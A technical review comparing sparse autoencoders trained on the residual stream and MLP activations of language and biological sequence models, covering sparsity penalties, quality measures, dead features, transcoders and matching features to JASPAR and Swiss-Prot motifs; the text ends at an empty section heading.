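# Sparse autoencoders on the residual stream and on MLP activations: feature quality, dead features and matches to biological motifs

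## What a sparse autoencoder learns, where it is attached, and what a motif is

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the activations of a larger one, which are the numbers the larger network computes between input and output. The SAE represents each vector of activations as a sum of a few directions from a long learned list. Ideally each direction, or feature, stands for one concept that a person could name, such as a legal term in a language model or a zinc finger in a protein model. Researchers have trained SAEs on language models and on models of DNA, RNA and proteins. One attraction of biology is that researchers can check features against existing catalogues of meaningful sequence patterns.

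Single neurons are hard to interpret because many of them respond to unrelated inputs. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) describe one in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. A common explanation is superposition: the network represents more features than it has dimensions by giving each feature its own direction and letting the directions overlap. A plane, for example, has room for only two perpendicular directions, but it can hold three unit vectors at 120 degrees to one another, any two of which have a dot product of −1/2. If one feature is on, a reading along its own vector gives 1 and readings along the other two give −1/2, which a cut-off at zero removes. If two are on at once, each reads 1/2 instead of 1. The scheme therefore works as long as features are rarely on together,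 and hundreds of dimensions have room for far more nearly perpendicular directions than dimensions. For large models superposition is still a hypothesis, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) note in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, and neurons can respond to mixtures for other reasons too.

### The equations

Let $x$ be an activation vector with $n$ entries, and let the SAE have $M$ features, usually many more than $n$. The encoder turns $x$ into a code $f$, and the decoder turns the code back into an approximation of $x$:

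$$f(x) = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}})$$

$$\hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f(x) + b_{\text{dec}} = b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_{i=1}^{M} f_i(x)\,d_i$$

Here $\sigma$ is a nonlinearity that leaves most entries of the code at zero, and the two $b$ terms are learned offsets. (Bricken and colleagues also subtract the decoder's offset from $x$ before encoding.) Feature $i$ fires on an input when $f_i(x)$ is above zero. It has two directions, which can differ. Row $i$ of $W_{\text{enc}}$ detects the feature, and column $i$ of $W_{\text{dec}}$, written $d_i$, adds it to the reconstruction. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, force the two to be identical, partly to remove the doubt about which one counts as "the" direction. Where they differ, anyone who reports a cosine similarity for a feature has to say which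 direction they used.

$M$ is the dictionary size, and $M/n$ is the expansion factor. For example, *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable Structure in Small Gene Language Models* (Guan, He and Zhang, 2025) uses an expansion factor of 32 and gets 8,192 features, which implies that the activations are 256 numbers wide.

Training minimises a loss with two competing parts:

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda\, S(f(x))$$

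The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second penalises codes with too much activity, and $\lambda$ sets its weight relative to the first. Some recipes add a third term to revive dead features, which are those that never fire. No term measures whether a feature corresponds to a concept, so researchers have to check that afterwards.

### Four ways to enforce sparsity

Ideally, the training penalty would be the L0 norm, the number of non-zero entries in the code. But this count gives no useful gradient because it is flat almost everywhere and then jumps. The early recipe therefore pairs a ReLU, which sets negative values to zero, with an L1 penalty, the sum of the code's entries. The SAE can reduce this penalty without becoming sparser by halving every $f_i$ and doubling the length of every $d_i$, so most L1 recipes fix the length of each $d_i$ at one.

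L1 penalizes the size of an activation as well as its presence, which causes shrinkage. Suppose the encoder computes 2.0, 0.9, 0.3 and −0.5 for four features before the nonlinearity, and the 0.3 is noise. A ReLU lets it through. Lowering every offset by 0.4 removes the noise but also reduces the two real features to 1.6 and 0.5, so the reconstruction is too weak. Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) use this argument in *Jumping Ahead* to motivate JumpReLU, a nonlinearity that passes a value unchanged if it exceeds a threshold and otherwise returns zero. A threshold of 0.5 removes the noise in the example and leaves 2.0 and 0.9 unchanged. Training sets a separate threshold for each feature, and the penalty is L0 itself. To get round the missing gradient, Rajamanoharan and colleagues substitute an estimate that is non-zero only when a value falls in a narrow window around the threshold.

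TopK drops the penalty. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, keep the $k$ largest values for each input and set the rest to zero, so $k = 2$ would also return 2.0 and 0.9 here. The drawback is that $k$ is the same for every input, however simple or complicated. Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024), in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, instead keep the $n \times k$ largest values across a batch of $n$ inputs. Suppose a batch contains the input above and a second with values 1.5, 1.2, 1.0 and 0.1, again with $k = 2$. The four largest values are 2.0, 1.5, 1.2 and 1.0, so the first input keeps one feature and the second keeps three. After training, an input's code should not depend on the other inputs in its batch, so Bussmann and colleagues switch to a fixed threshold, which they estimate by averaging the smallest value kept in each of many batches.

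SAEs are easier to compare at equal sparsity with TopK and BatchTopK, because the researcher sets the sparsity directly. With L1 and JumpReLU in their standard forms, the researcher sets $\lambda$ and finds out the sparsity only after training, so matching the sparsity of two SAEs takes a series of training runs, and the match is often only approximate.

### Where the activations come from

An SAE can be attached at several points in a network, and the choice determines which activations it learns to reconstruct. ESM-2-8M, a small protein language model that Simon and Zou (2024) study in *InterPLM*, is a transformer. It turns each amino acid of a protein into a vector and passes the vectors through a stack of six blocks. Each block contains an attention layer, which moves information between positions, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each position separately.

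Follow a single cysteine through block $\ell$. It arrives as a vector $h_{\ell-1}$ of 320 numbers. The attention layer computes another 320 numbers from this position and the others, and the block adds them on. The MLP then multiplies the sum by a matrix that widens it to 1,280 numbers, applies a nonlinearity to each of them separately, and projects the result back down to 320. The block adds that too. Leaving out the normalisation steps:

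$$h' = h_{\ell-1} + \text{Attn}(h_{\ell-1})$$

$$a = \sigma(W_1 h' + b_1), \qquad m = W_2\,a + b_2, \qquad h_\ell = h' + m$$

(This $\sigma$ is the MLP's own nonlinearity, separate from the SAE's.) Three of these tensors matter for what follows.

| Tensor | Symbol | Width in ESM-2-8M | What it holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residual stream | $h_\ell$ | 320 | The embedding plus everything that all layers so far have added |
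| MLP post-activation | $a$ | 1,280 | The MLP's hidden neurons after the nonlinearity |
| MLP output | $m$ | 320 | The contribution of this one MLP |

The residual stream is the running sum of the amino acid embedding and the outputs of earlier layers, so a feature that an SAE finds there may have come from any of them. The MLP output contains only what one layer's MLP adds to that sum.

The post-activation also differs from the residual stream in having what Barez and colleagues describe as a privileged basis. The nonlinearity acts on each hidden neuron separately, so the individual axes matter to the computation, and a single neuron might plausibly carry a concept. The residual stream has no such basis, because one could rotate the whole space, adjust the surrounding matrices to match, and leave the computation essentially unchanged.

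The term "MLP SAE" is ambiguous because papers often use it for an SAE on either of the last two tensors in the table. Bricken and colleagues train on the post-activation, which is 512 neurons wide in their one-layer model, while Rajamanoharan and colleagues train on the MLP output. Width alone doesn't identify the tensor, since 512 is also the width of the residual stream in Pythia-70M, one of the language models that Cunningham and colleagues use. In ESM-2-8M, an expansion factor of 8 would mean 2,560 features on the MLP output but 10,240 on the post-activation.

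### Measures of feature quality

*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) defines the quality of an SAE as how well its learned directions align with semantically meaningful features. Researchers cannot measure this directly in a real model because no one has a list of its true features, so they use proxy measures.

The simplest measure is reconstruction error, the mean of $\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2$. Activations differ in scale between layers and models, so papers usually divide this by the error from always predicting the average activation. A value of 0 then means perfect reconstruction, and 1 means no better than predicting the average. When reported as a measure, L0 is the average number of features that fire on one input. The two need to be read together because an SAE can nearly always reconstruct better by using more active features. Even together, they can be misleading.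 Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely wide SAE with one active feature per input could reconstruct everything perfectly by storing a separate entry for every possible vector, but would explain nothing.

Loss recovered tests whether the reconstruction preserves what the larger model needs. One runs the model with $\hat{x}$ in place of $x$ and looks at its prediction loss. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, a suite of tests for SAEs, give the formula as

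$$\frac{H^* - H_0}{H_{\text{orig}} - H_0}$$

where $H_{\text{orig}}$ is the model's normal loss, $H^*$ the loss with the reconstruction in place, and $H_0$ the loss when zeros replace the activations. A score of 1 means no damage. The trouble is $H_0$. Zeroing the residual stream wrecks the model, while zeroing one MLP often does much less harm, because everything else in the stream survives. Say the normal loss is 3.0 and an SAE raises it to 3.4. If zeroing gives a loss of 13, the SAE scores 0.96; if zeroing gives 3.8, the same damage scores 0.5. So a higher figure on the residual stream than on an MLP need not mean a better SAE. Gao and colleagues consider it more natural to ask how much training compute a model with the same damaged loss would have needed. Rajamanoharan and colleagues report the plain increase in loss.

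None of these measures looks at individual features. The automated interpretability score does. A language model reads examples on which a feature fires, writes a short description, and then uses the description to predict where the feature will fire in other examples. Papers score the predictions differently. Cunningham and colleagues take the correlation between predicted and actual activation strengths. Karvonen and colleagues ask only for a yes or no on each test sequence and report accuracy, which *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) writes as

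$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} \mathbf{1}[\hat{y}_m = y_m]$$

with $M$ now the number of test sequences, $y_m$ the truth and $\hat{y}_m$ the guess. A correlation of 0.5 and an accuracy of 0.5 are very different results, since on a test set split evenly between the two answers a coin would get the second. Descriptions can also be too broad and still do well. Gao and colleagues cite a feature that fires at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop", for which an explanation covering every "stop" earned a high score under an earlier version of the method.

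When a trusted annotation exists, such as a database entry marking certain positions in a sequence, no language model needs to judge. The researcher picks a threshold above which the feature counts as firing. Precision is then the share of firing positions that carry the annotation, and recall is the share of annotated positions on which the feature fires. F1 combines them:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

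F1 is high only when precision and recall are both high, and it depends heavily on what counts as one item. Simon and Zou give the example of a feature that fires on two conserved positions in tyrosine recombinase domains, which are hundreds of amino acids long. All its firings are correct, but its recall per amino acid is 0.011, which would put F1 near 0.02. They therefore calculate precision per amino acid and recall per domain, counting a domain as found if the feature fires correctly anywhere inside it. This raises the feature's recall to 1.0. The rule is reasonable for a specialised feature but generous, and the resulting F1 is not comparable to one computed position by position.

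### Motifs and the databases that list them

A motif is a short recurring sequence pattern with a biological role. The standard example is the binding site of a transcription factor, a protein that attaches to DNA and raises or lowers the activity of nearby genes. The protein tolerates some variation, so its binding sites are similar but not identical. Suppose an experiment found five sites with the invented, aligned sequences TTATCT, TTATCT, TTATCA, CTATCT and TTAACT. Counting the letters at each position gives four Ts and one C in the first, five Ts in the second, five As in the third, and so on. The table of these counts is called a position frequency matrix.

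JASPAR, an open database of transcription factor binding profiles, stores its motifs in this form. Its entry for the human factor GATA6 rests on 79,444 sites and is 13 positions long. Dividing the counts by the number of sites gives the probability of each letter. Six of the positions look like this:

| Position | A | C | G | T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.94 |
| 7 | 0.06 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.91 |
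| 8 | 0.97 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 9 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.96 |
| 10 | 0.01 | 0.96 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| 12 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.29 |

Positions 6 to 10 almost always spell TTATC, and TATC read on the opposite strand of the DNA is GATA, hence the name. Position 12 hardly matters. A position weight matrix (PWM) replaces each probability $p$ in the table with $\log_2(p/0.25)$, where 0.25 is the assumed chance of each letter in random DNA. Favoured letters therefore get positive weights and disfavoured letters get negative ones. A candidate site's score is the sum of its weights. Over positions 6 to 10, TTATC scores 9.6, and changing its second-to-last letter to G lowers the score to 2.2.

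Sliding a PWM along a genome and keeping the high scores yields a map of predicted sites. *JASPAR 2026 tracks for 8 assemblies* (Perez, 2026) announces such maps for eight genomes and reports that JASPAR's main collection, CORE, holds 2,633 non-redundant profiles in its 2026 release. Curators admit a profile to CORE only if a separate publication supports it. Profiles without such support go into a second collection, UNVALIDATED, to which *JASPAR 2026* (2026) added 433 profiles. The maps are computed from sequence, using profiles that come from experiments. Guan and colleagues convert each predicted site in a map of this kind into labels on single nucleotides, then score their features against those labels. A feature that reproduced a PWM exactly would score very well on this test, even at places where the protein never binds in a living cell.

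Swiss-Prot, the manually reviewed part of the UniProt protein database, labels stretches of individual proteins, such as catalytic sites, zinc fingers, disulfide bonds, phosphorylated residues, targeting signals and whole domains. Simon and Zou use 433 of these concepts, which cover anywhere from one amino acid to hundreds. The labels don't include a table of letter preferences, so a feature can match a Swiss-Prot label only by its location in a protein. A JASPAR profile also allows a comparison of which letters the feature prefers at each position.

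## Comparisons of the residual stream and the MLP within one model

The choice of activations to train an SAE on ought to matter, because the residual stream, the MLP post-activation and the MLP output hold different information. Nearly all the evidence on how much it matters comes from language models, and most studies compare only two of the three.

### Why the sites should differ

Every layer adds to the residual stream, so neighbouring layers should have features in common. Lawson, Farnik and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs* by training a single SAE on the residual stream of all layers, treating the vectors from different layers as separate training examples. For each feature, they calculated the variance of the layer number at which it fires, weighted by how strongly it fires. Over 10 million tokens, the average variance for one feature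 was 54 to 88% of the variance for all features pooled, depending on the model. It would be 0% if every feature belonged to a single layer, so features do recur across layers. On any one token, though, the variance was only about 1 to 10% of the feature's total, which means that a feature fires mostly at one layer per token, but that layer differs from token to token.

Features don't stay active across layers in the SAE trained by Lawson and colleagues, who had expected them to because the residual stream preserves what earlier layers wrote. The TopK rule may be part of the reason. The SAE keeps only 32 features per vector, so a feature can drop out when later layers write something stronger, even if its direction is still present in the stream.

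Poduval, Yeung and colleagues (2026), in *ReSAE*, measured the overlap more directly. They fitted an affine map (a matrix multiplication plus a constant) that predicts the residual stream at a later layer, $h^{(y)}$, from the stream at an earlier one, $h^{(x)}$. They then trained the later layer's SAE only on what the map fails to predict:

$$r = h^{(y)} - \left(A\,h^{(x)} + c\right)$$

The map alone explains a large share of the later layer's variance in both Pythia-1.4B and Google's Gemma-2-9B, so an ordinary SAE at that layer partly relearns what an earlier SAE has already learned. Training on what the map leaves unexplained gave less redundant dictionaries. In one Pythia-1.4B setting, the average cosine similarity between a decoder direction and its closest match fell from 0.222 to 0.189. In Gemma-2-9B, classifiers that used a single feature reached 84.0% accuracy, against 78.6% with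 ordinary SAEs. In Pythia-1.4B, however, ordinary SAEs usually did better at removing a misleading cue from a classifier by switching features off.

A residual stream feature that matches a motif at layer 5 may be a copy of one from layer 2, so finding it at layer 5 is weak evidence about where the model computes it.

The MLP post-activation comes from only one layer and has a privileged basis, so a feature there can coincide with a single neuron. This is easy to check because, if $d_i$ has length one, its cosine similarity with neuron $j$ is its $j$-th entry.

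A little algebra connects the post-activation with the MLP output. Substituting an SAE's reconstruction of $a$ into $m = W_2\,a + b_2$ gives

$$\hat{m} = W_2\,b_{\text{dec}} + b_2 + \sum_{i=1}^{M} f_i(a)\,W_2\,d_i$$

An SAE on the post-activation thus also decomposes the MLP output without further training, with the same code and with $W_2 d_i$ as the directions. An SAE on the MLP output doesn't decompose the post-activation in the same way, because $W_2$ discards information. In ESM-2-8M, $W_2$ turns 1,280 numbers into 320, so at least 960 dimensions of the post-activation have no effect on the rest of the model. An SAE on the post-activation still has to reconstruct them, since its loss counts errors in all 1,280 dimensions equally. An SAE on the MLP output doesn't, but its directions no longer line up with neurons.

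### Early attempts on MLP neurons

In 2023, Cunningham and colleagues concluded that their method suited the residual stream, their main subject, best. When they applied it to MLP neurons, many of the resulting features were more interpretable than the neurons, but many others never fired on the entire corpus. Except in early layers, fewer than half the features in a dictionary twice as wide as the MLP might be active enough to score. That left fewer usable features than neurons, although a wide dictionary is meant to provide more. Giving the encoder and decoder separate matrices kept more MLP features alive, whereas sharing one matrix had done no harm on the residual stream.

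Their interpretability scores don't show that residual stream features are better than MLP features, however, because the dictionaries were trained differently. In the main comparison, the residual stream dictionaries had twice as many features as dimensions, while the MLP dictionaries had equal numbers, and the sparsity penalties differed by a factor of nearly three. The scoring procedure also skips any feature that varies in fewer than 20 of 50,000 text fragments, so the MLP averages exclude those features. The residual stream dictionaries also had weaknesses. Their advantage over older methods shrank with depth and was minimal in the last layer. Replacing the layer 2 activations of Pythia-70M with their reconstruction raised the model's perplexity, roughly the number of next tokens it is choosing between, from 25 to 40.

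Soon afterwards, Bricken and colleagues reported success on the post-activation of their one-layer, 512-neuron model. They trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features, studied one with 4,096 in detail, and argued that its typical feature was interpretable. Their set-up differed from the earlier one in several ways:

| | Cunningham and colleagues | Bricken and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Language model | Pythia models with several layers | One layer |
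| Activation vectors for training | 5 to 50 million | 8 billion |
| Encoder and decoder | Shared matrix, separate in some MLP runs | Separate matrices |
| Decoder offset | None | Learned |
| Dead features | No remedy yet | Reset during training |

The amount of data differs by a factor of at least 160, and Bricken and colleagues found that more data made features subjectively sharper. They also found that resetting dead features, which they call resampling, let a dictionary of a given size represent more. The offset probably matters more on an MLP than on the stream. ReLU outputs are never negative, so their average is well above zero, and without an offset the SAE has to use features to represent that average. Depth may also have mattered, because the only layer of a one-layer model is an early layer, and Cunningham and colleagues had also done well on early layers. With so many differences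 at once, it is impossible to tell which mattered most, but dead features on an MLP were clearly not inevitable.

### Dead features and effective rank

A fairer test compares sites inside one model with the same SAE settings. Llama Scope, a public collection of SAEs for Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, comes close: its SAEs on the residual stream, the attention output and the MLP output all have 32,768 features and an L0 of 50. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs*, evaluated them, counting a feature as dead if it never fired in 10 million tokens. Dead features were most common in the attention outputs of all layers and the MLP outputs of the last two. The other MLP outputs had fewer, as did the residual stream. (Gemma Scope, a similar collection for Gemma 2, is harder to use for this purpose because its attention SAEs reconstruct a different tensor,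 the output of the attention heads before projection.)

Wang and colleagues connect the pattern to effective rank, which measures how many dimensions a set of activations really uses. Let $s_k$ be the singular values of the centred activations, which describe how far the data spread along each of their principal directions. Then

$$p_k = \frac{s_k}{\sum_j s_j}, \qquad \text{effective rank} = \exp\Big(-\sum_k p_k \log p_k\Big)$$

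Effective rank reflects how many directions activations spread across, and how evenly. It is 4 for four directions with equal spread, but about 2.7 if the spreads are 1, 1, 0.1 and 0.1. In Llama-3.1-8B, the effective rank is around 60% of the width for the attention output and around 90% for both the MLP output and the residual stream. Wang and colleagues also kept only the top principal directions of the activations at layer 15. To recover 99% of the model's loss, they needed 39.1% of the directions for the attention output, but 95.3% for the MLP output and 96.9% for the residual stream.

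Low rank could kill features at the start of training. An SAE's features begin as random directions in the full space. If the data occupy only part of that space, many features start out nearly perpendicular to the data, lose the TopK competition on every input, receive no gradient and never recover. Wang and colleagues are careful to call the causal mechanism unresolved, and their own training runs show that rank is not the whole story. These are the shares of dead features in dictionaries of 32,768, at three levels of sparsity:

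| Site | Effective rank (of 4,096) | L0 = 32 | L0 = 64 | L0 = 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 7, attention output | 2,351 | 90.3% | 75.7% | 57.0% |
| Layer 7, residual stream | 3,664 | 6.7% | 0.06% | 0.00% |
| Layer 15, attention output | 2,506 | 79.9% | 54.7% | 25.6% |
| Layer 15, residual stream | 3,611 | 45.7% | 8.0% | 0.12% |
| Layer 23, attention output | 2,654 | 70.5% | 56.7% | 39.0% |
| Layer 23, residual stream | 3,634 | 0.26% | 0.09% | 0.09% |

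The rank explanation predicts the gap between attention and the residual stream. But at an L0 of 32, nearly half the features are dead at layer 15 of the residual stream and almost none at layer 23, even though the two layers have almost the same effective rank. Comparing an MLP with the stream only at layer 15 could therefore lead to the opposite conclusion from comparing them only at layer 23.

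The figure of 90% for the residual stream isn't universal either. Wang and colleagues list six further combinations of model and text, and in four of them the MLP output has a higher effective rank than the residual stream. The most extreme case is Qwen3-8B on code from GitHub, where the effective rank is 3,495 for the MLP output, 2,410 for the attention output and 2,000 for the residual stream. On Chinese text, the same model's residual stream has an effective rank of 3,140. So the ranking of sites depends on the data as well as the model.

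Llama Scope gives little reason to expect more dead features on the MLP output than on the residual stream, except near the end of the model. None of its SAEs reconstructs the MLP's post-activation values, so the question remains open for those.

### The input and output of one MLP

Farnik, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders*, got a less favourable result for the MLP output. They trained pairs of SAEs on Pythia models, one on an MLP's input and one on its output. Pythia runs attention and the MLP in parallel, so the MLP's input is the normalised residual stream from the start of the block. Comparing the two SAEs is therefore close to comparing the residual stream with the MLP output. Both SAEs had the same expansion factor, kept 32 features per token and trained on the same 300 million tokens.

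With an expansion factor of 64, the SAE on the MLP's input consistently had lower reconstruction error and a better loss-recovered score than the SAE on its output. That score is more trustworthy here than in most comparisons between sites, because zeroing an MLP's input does nearly the same damage as zeroing its output, since both remove what the MLP contributes in response to the text. In layer 3 of Pythia-70M, the number of dead features also grew faster with dictionary size in the SAEs on the output.

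The design has a confound, though. Farnik and colleagues wanted each output feature to depend on only a few input features, so they added a third term to the loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \text{MSE}(x,\hat{x}) + \text{MSE}(y,\hat{y}) + \frac{\lambda}{k^2}\sum_{i,j}\left|\frac{\partial f_i^{\text{out}}}{\partial f_j^{\text{in}}}\right|$$

Here $x$ and $y$ are the MLP's input and output, $k$ is the number of features kept, and the derivatives measure how much each output feature responds to each input feature. They form the Jacobian that gives the method its name. As $\lambda$ rises, almost all of the loss in quality occurs in the output SAE, and Farnik and colleagues leave the explanation to future work. Their comparison of the two sites uses $\lambda = 1$, which put the output SAE at a disadvantage, though it may have been small because the serious losses came at higher values. Setting $\lambda$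 to zero would remove this disadvantage by turning the pair into two ordinary SAEs.

Dictionary size might also explain part of the disagreement with Llama Scope. Its SAEs have an expansion factor of 8, and Farnik and colleagues found that the two sides differed more as their dictionaries grew.

### Does an MLP need an SAE?

Training SAEs on both sides of an MLP leaves the computation in between unexplained. A transcoder is an alternative that imitates the MLP. It takes the MLP's input $x$ and predicts the MLP's output through a wide layer of sparse features:

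$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \lVert \text{MLP}(x) - \text{TC}(x) \rVert_2^2 + \lambda\,\lVert f(x) \rVert_1$$

In *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024) compared the interpretability of transcoder features and SAE features. They drew 50 random features from a transcoder at layer 15 of Pythia-410M and 50 from an SAE on the MLP inputs at the same layer, shuffled them, and rated each without knowing its origin. They judged 41 of the transcoder's features and 38 of the SAE's to be interpretable, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But 16 of the SAE's interpretable features seemed to fire on one particular token whatever the context, compared with 6 of the transcoder's. This may be because the MLP's input still carries the identity of the current token, which the SAE has to reconstruct and the transcoder does not.

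Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, questioned how much of this a researcher has to learn in the first place. They found that many transcoder features are close copies of single neurons. Seeing what that means takes a little more detail about current MLPs, most of which are gated. Neuron $i$ takes two readings of the input, $g_i$ and $u_i$, each a dot product with its own row of weights, and multiplies them: $a_i = \sigma(g_i)\,u_i$. When $g_i$ is large and positive, $\sigma(g_i)$ is close to $g_i$, and

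$$g_i\,u_i = \tfrac{1}{4}\left[(g_i + u_i)^2 - (g_i - u_i)^2\right]$$

The neuron is therefore strongly positive for inputs along the sum of its two rows and strongly negative for inputs along their difference, so Shabalin and Piotrowski count each neuron as two features, one for each sign. They call a transcoder feature a neuron feature if its encoder and decoder both have a cosine similarity above about 0.6 or 0.7 with those of the same neuron. The cosine similarity between two random directions in a space of a few thousand dimensions rarely reaches 0.1.

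Across 13 public transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models, neuron features were rare in early layers and common in late ones. In the late layers of the Gemma 3 models, they ranged from 5.9% of the dictionary in the smallest model to 37.1% in the largest, but they fired so often that they accounted for 57.9 to 82.8% of all activations. They were also the most reproducible part of the dictionary. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained pairs of transcoders that differed only in their random seed. With 32,000 features, about 9,800 had a close match in the other run, and 7,600 of those were neuron features. With a million features, only 22,000 had a match. By comparison, the layer itself has 20,480 neurons, counting each sign separately.

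Another test compared how the transcoder and the MLP respond to small changes in their input. The cosine similarity between the two responses was about 0.3 with either the whole dictionary or the neuron features alone, and about 0.05 with only the remaining features. This suggests that much of what a transcoder learns beyond the neurons improves reconstruction without matching the MLP's computation.

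These counts are limited evidence that training aligns features with neurons, because initialisation can also do so. When Shabalin and Piotrowski started the encoder from neuron directions instead of random ones, the share of features with an encoder similarity above 0.5 rose from 11% to 92%. Initialisation is less likely to explain the random-seed result, because those runs started from random directions and still ended up at the same neurons.

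These results do not show that neurons are monosemantic. Shabalin and Piotrowski found neurons about as coherent as transcoder features when they looked only at the strongest activations, but noticeably less coherent when they used examples from the full range of activation. A feature that points along a neuron typically fires only about a third as often as the neuron. It behaves more like the neuron with its weaker and more mixed activity removed than like the neuron itself.

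Bricken and colleagues explain why a network might learn polysemantic neurons even without superposition. Suppose four equally common contexts, A to D, each determine a different next token, and the network has one neuron that is either on or off. If the neuron fires only for A, the network predicts the next token perfectly in that context and splits its probability evenly among three tokens in the others, for an average loss of $\tfrac{3}{4}\ln 3 \approx 0.82$. If the neuron is polysemantic and fires for both A and B, the network always splits its probability between two tokens, and the loss is lower, at $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$.

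Learned features also detect narrow concepts better than neurons do. Shabalin and Piotrowski searched for features that detect 1,500 specific two-word phrases. The best transcoder feature had the target phrase in its top example 75.6% of the time, while the best neuron almost never did. In another case, three polysemantic neurons in Gemma 3 4B responded to the Russian word for "red", while the transcoder combined neurons into features that represented only red.

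Whether it is worth training a dictionary on an MLP thus depends on the purpose. Neurons are a strong baseline for describing what a late layer computes. A layer reduced to its most active neurons, with a small trained correction, preserved the model's predictions better than a transcoder did, although it reconstructed the MLP output less accurately. Learned features did much better than neurons at cataloguing specific short patterns. Motifs, like the two-word phrases, are short, specific and individually rare, which is a reason not to rely on neurons alone in a DNA or protein model. This is only an analogy, though, and comparing learned features with the neurons takes little effort.

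### What this implies for DNA, RNA and protein models

No published study appears to train SAEs on both the residual stream and the MLP post-activations of the same DNA, RNA or protein model under matched settings. Any preference between the two for finding motifs is therefore based on inference from language models and from the architecture.

An MLP processes each position separately, so it can recognise a motif several letters long only after attention has brought information about the neighbouring letters to one position. The residual stream collects the work of all earlier layers, which makes it the natural place to test whether a model represents a motif at all. Examining the MLP can show whether a particular layer contributes to recognising the motif. Failing to find the motif there would not answer either question, because attention also writes to the stream.

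Dead features are harder to predict. Wang and colleagues mention that the residual stream has clearly low rank on some narrow datasets, and the results for Qwen3-8B on code fit this pattern. A genome, with its four-letter alphabet and long repeats, may or may not be narrow in the same sense. Measuring the effective rank of the activations before training an SAE would answer this with little compute.

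Some coordinates of a genomic model's MLP output can also have much larger activations than the rest. In *Structure is not mechanism*, Tzanakakis, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026) searched text and genomic models for such coordinates, which are entries of $m$, not hidden neurons. They tested the selected coordinate in 20 models on 24 new inputs, and it had the largest activation in its layer every time. In DNABERT-2, a DNA model, setting the selected coordinate to zero damaged the model's predictions at least ten times as much as zeroing a comparison coordinate with large weights. Evo 2, another DNA model, had no coordinate extreme enough to meet their criterion.

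A coordinate like that could distort an SAE on the MLP output. Squared error gives the most weight to the largest numbers, so the SAE could get a low overall error by reconstructing one coordinate well and the rest badly. In five of the 20 models, the extreme value always appeared at a fixed position and didn't depend on the input. For those models, leaving that position out of the training data might be enough, as Wang and colleagues do with the tokens that mark the start and end of a text.

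A matched experiment would also need to give the two SAEs either the same expansion factor or the same dictionary size. In ESM-2-8M, equal expansion factors give the post-activation SAE four times as many features as the residual stream SAE, and so four times as many chances to match a database entry by luck. Equal dictionary sizes remove that advantage but leave the post-activation SAE with a quarter of the expansion factor. Running both versions, with the same L0 and the same sample for counting dead features, would show whether the choice affects the result. F1 scores against Swiss-Prot labels would be directly comparable, because they depend only on where features fire. Decoder directions have 320 entries in the residual stream SAE and 1,280 in the post-activation SAE, so comparing them takes an extra step. Multiplying the longer ones by $W_2$ maps them into the residual stream's space,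 where cosine similarities between the two dictionaries can be computed.

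## Sweeps over dictionary size and length of training

The compute needed to train an SAE is roughly proportional to the number of features multiplied by the number of training steps. Both settings also affect which features the SAE learns. A motif that seems absent from a model may therefore appear in a larger SAE on the same layer, or in one trained on more data.

### What a larger dictionary changes

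At a fixed L0, a larger dictionary usually reconstructs better because more directions are available for each input. A larger dictionary also often has several narrower features in place of one broad feature from a smaller dictionary, which researchers call feature splitting.

Binding sites for the GATA family of transcription factors usually have A or T before GATA and A or G after it, which makes four variants: AGATAA, AGATAG, TGATAA and TGATAG. In a hypothetical example, a small SAE has one feature that fires on all four, while a larger SAE has a separate feature for each. If the variants are equally common and every feature detects its variants perfectly, the broad feature has an F1 of 1 against a label for the whole family. Each narrow feature has a precision of 1 but a recall of only 0.25, so its F1 is 0.4. A comparison that scores each SAE by its best-matching feature would therefore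 rate the larger one as much worse on GATA sites, even though its four features together cover every site.

Absorption is harder to notice. Suppose the larger SAE keeps a general GATA feature and adds one for AGATAA. Let $g$ and $s$ be perpendicular directions of length one, standing for "GATA site" and "AGATAA in particular", so that an AGATAA site has the activation $g + s$. The SAE can write this in two ways:

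$$g + s \;=\; 1\cdot g + 1\cdot s \;=\; \sqrt{2}\cdot\frac{g+s}{\sqrt{2}}$$

Keeping the directions separate takes two active features and adds 2 to the L1 penalty, while merging them takes one active feature and adds about 1.41, so merging helps whether the SAE limits L0 or L1. The general feature then does not fire at AGATAA sites but does fire at the other three variants, so it looks like a GATA detector with unexplained gaps. The merged feature also has a cosine similarity of only 0.71 with $s$, which makes it harder to identify by its direction.

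SAEs trained on protein models show something like feature splitting. In *From Mechanistic Interpretability to Mechanistic Biology*, Adams, Bai and colleagues (2025) trained TopK SAEs on the residual stream of the 650-million-parameter version of ESM-2. They found several alpha-helix features that were active under narrower conditions, such as at the beginning of a helix or in a helix buried inside the protein, rather than a single feature for all alpha helices.

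### Scaling in language models

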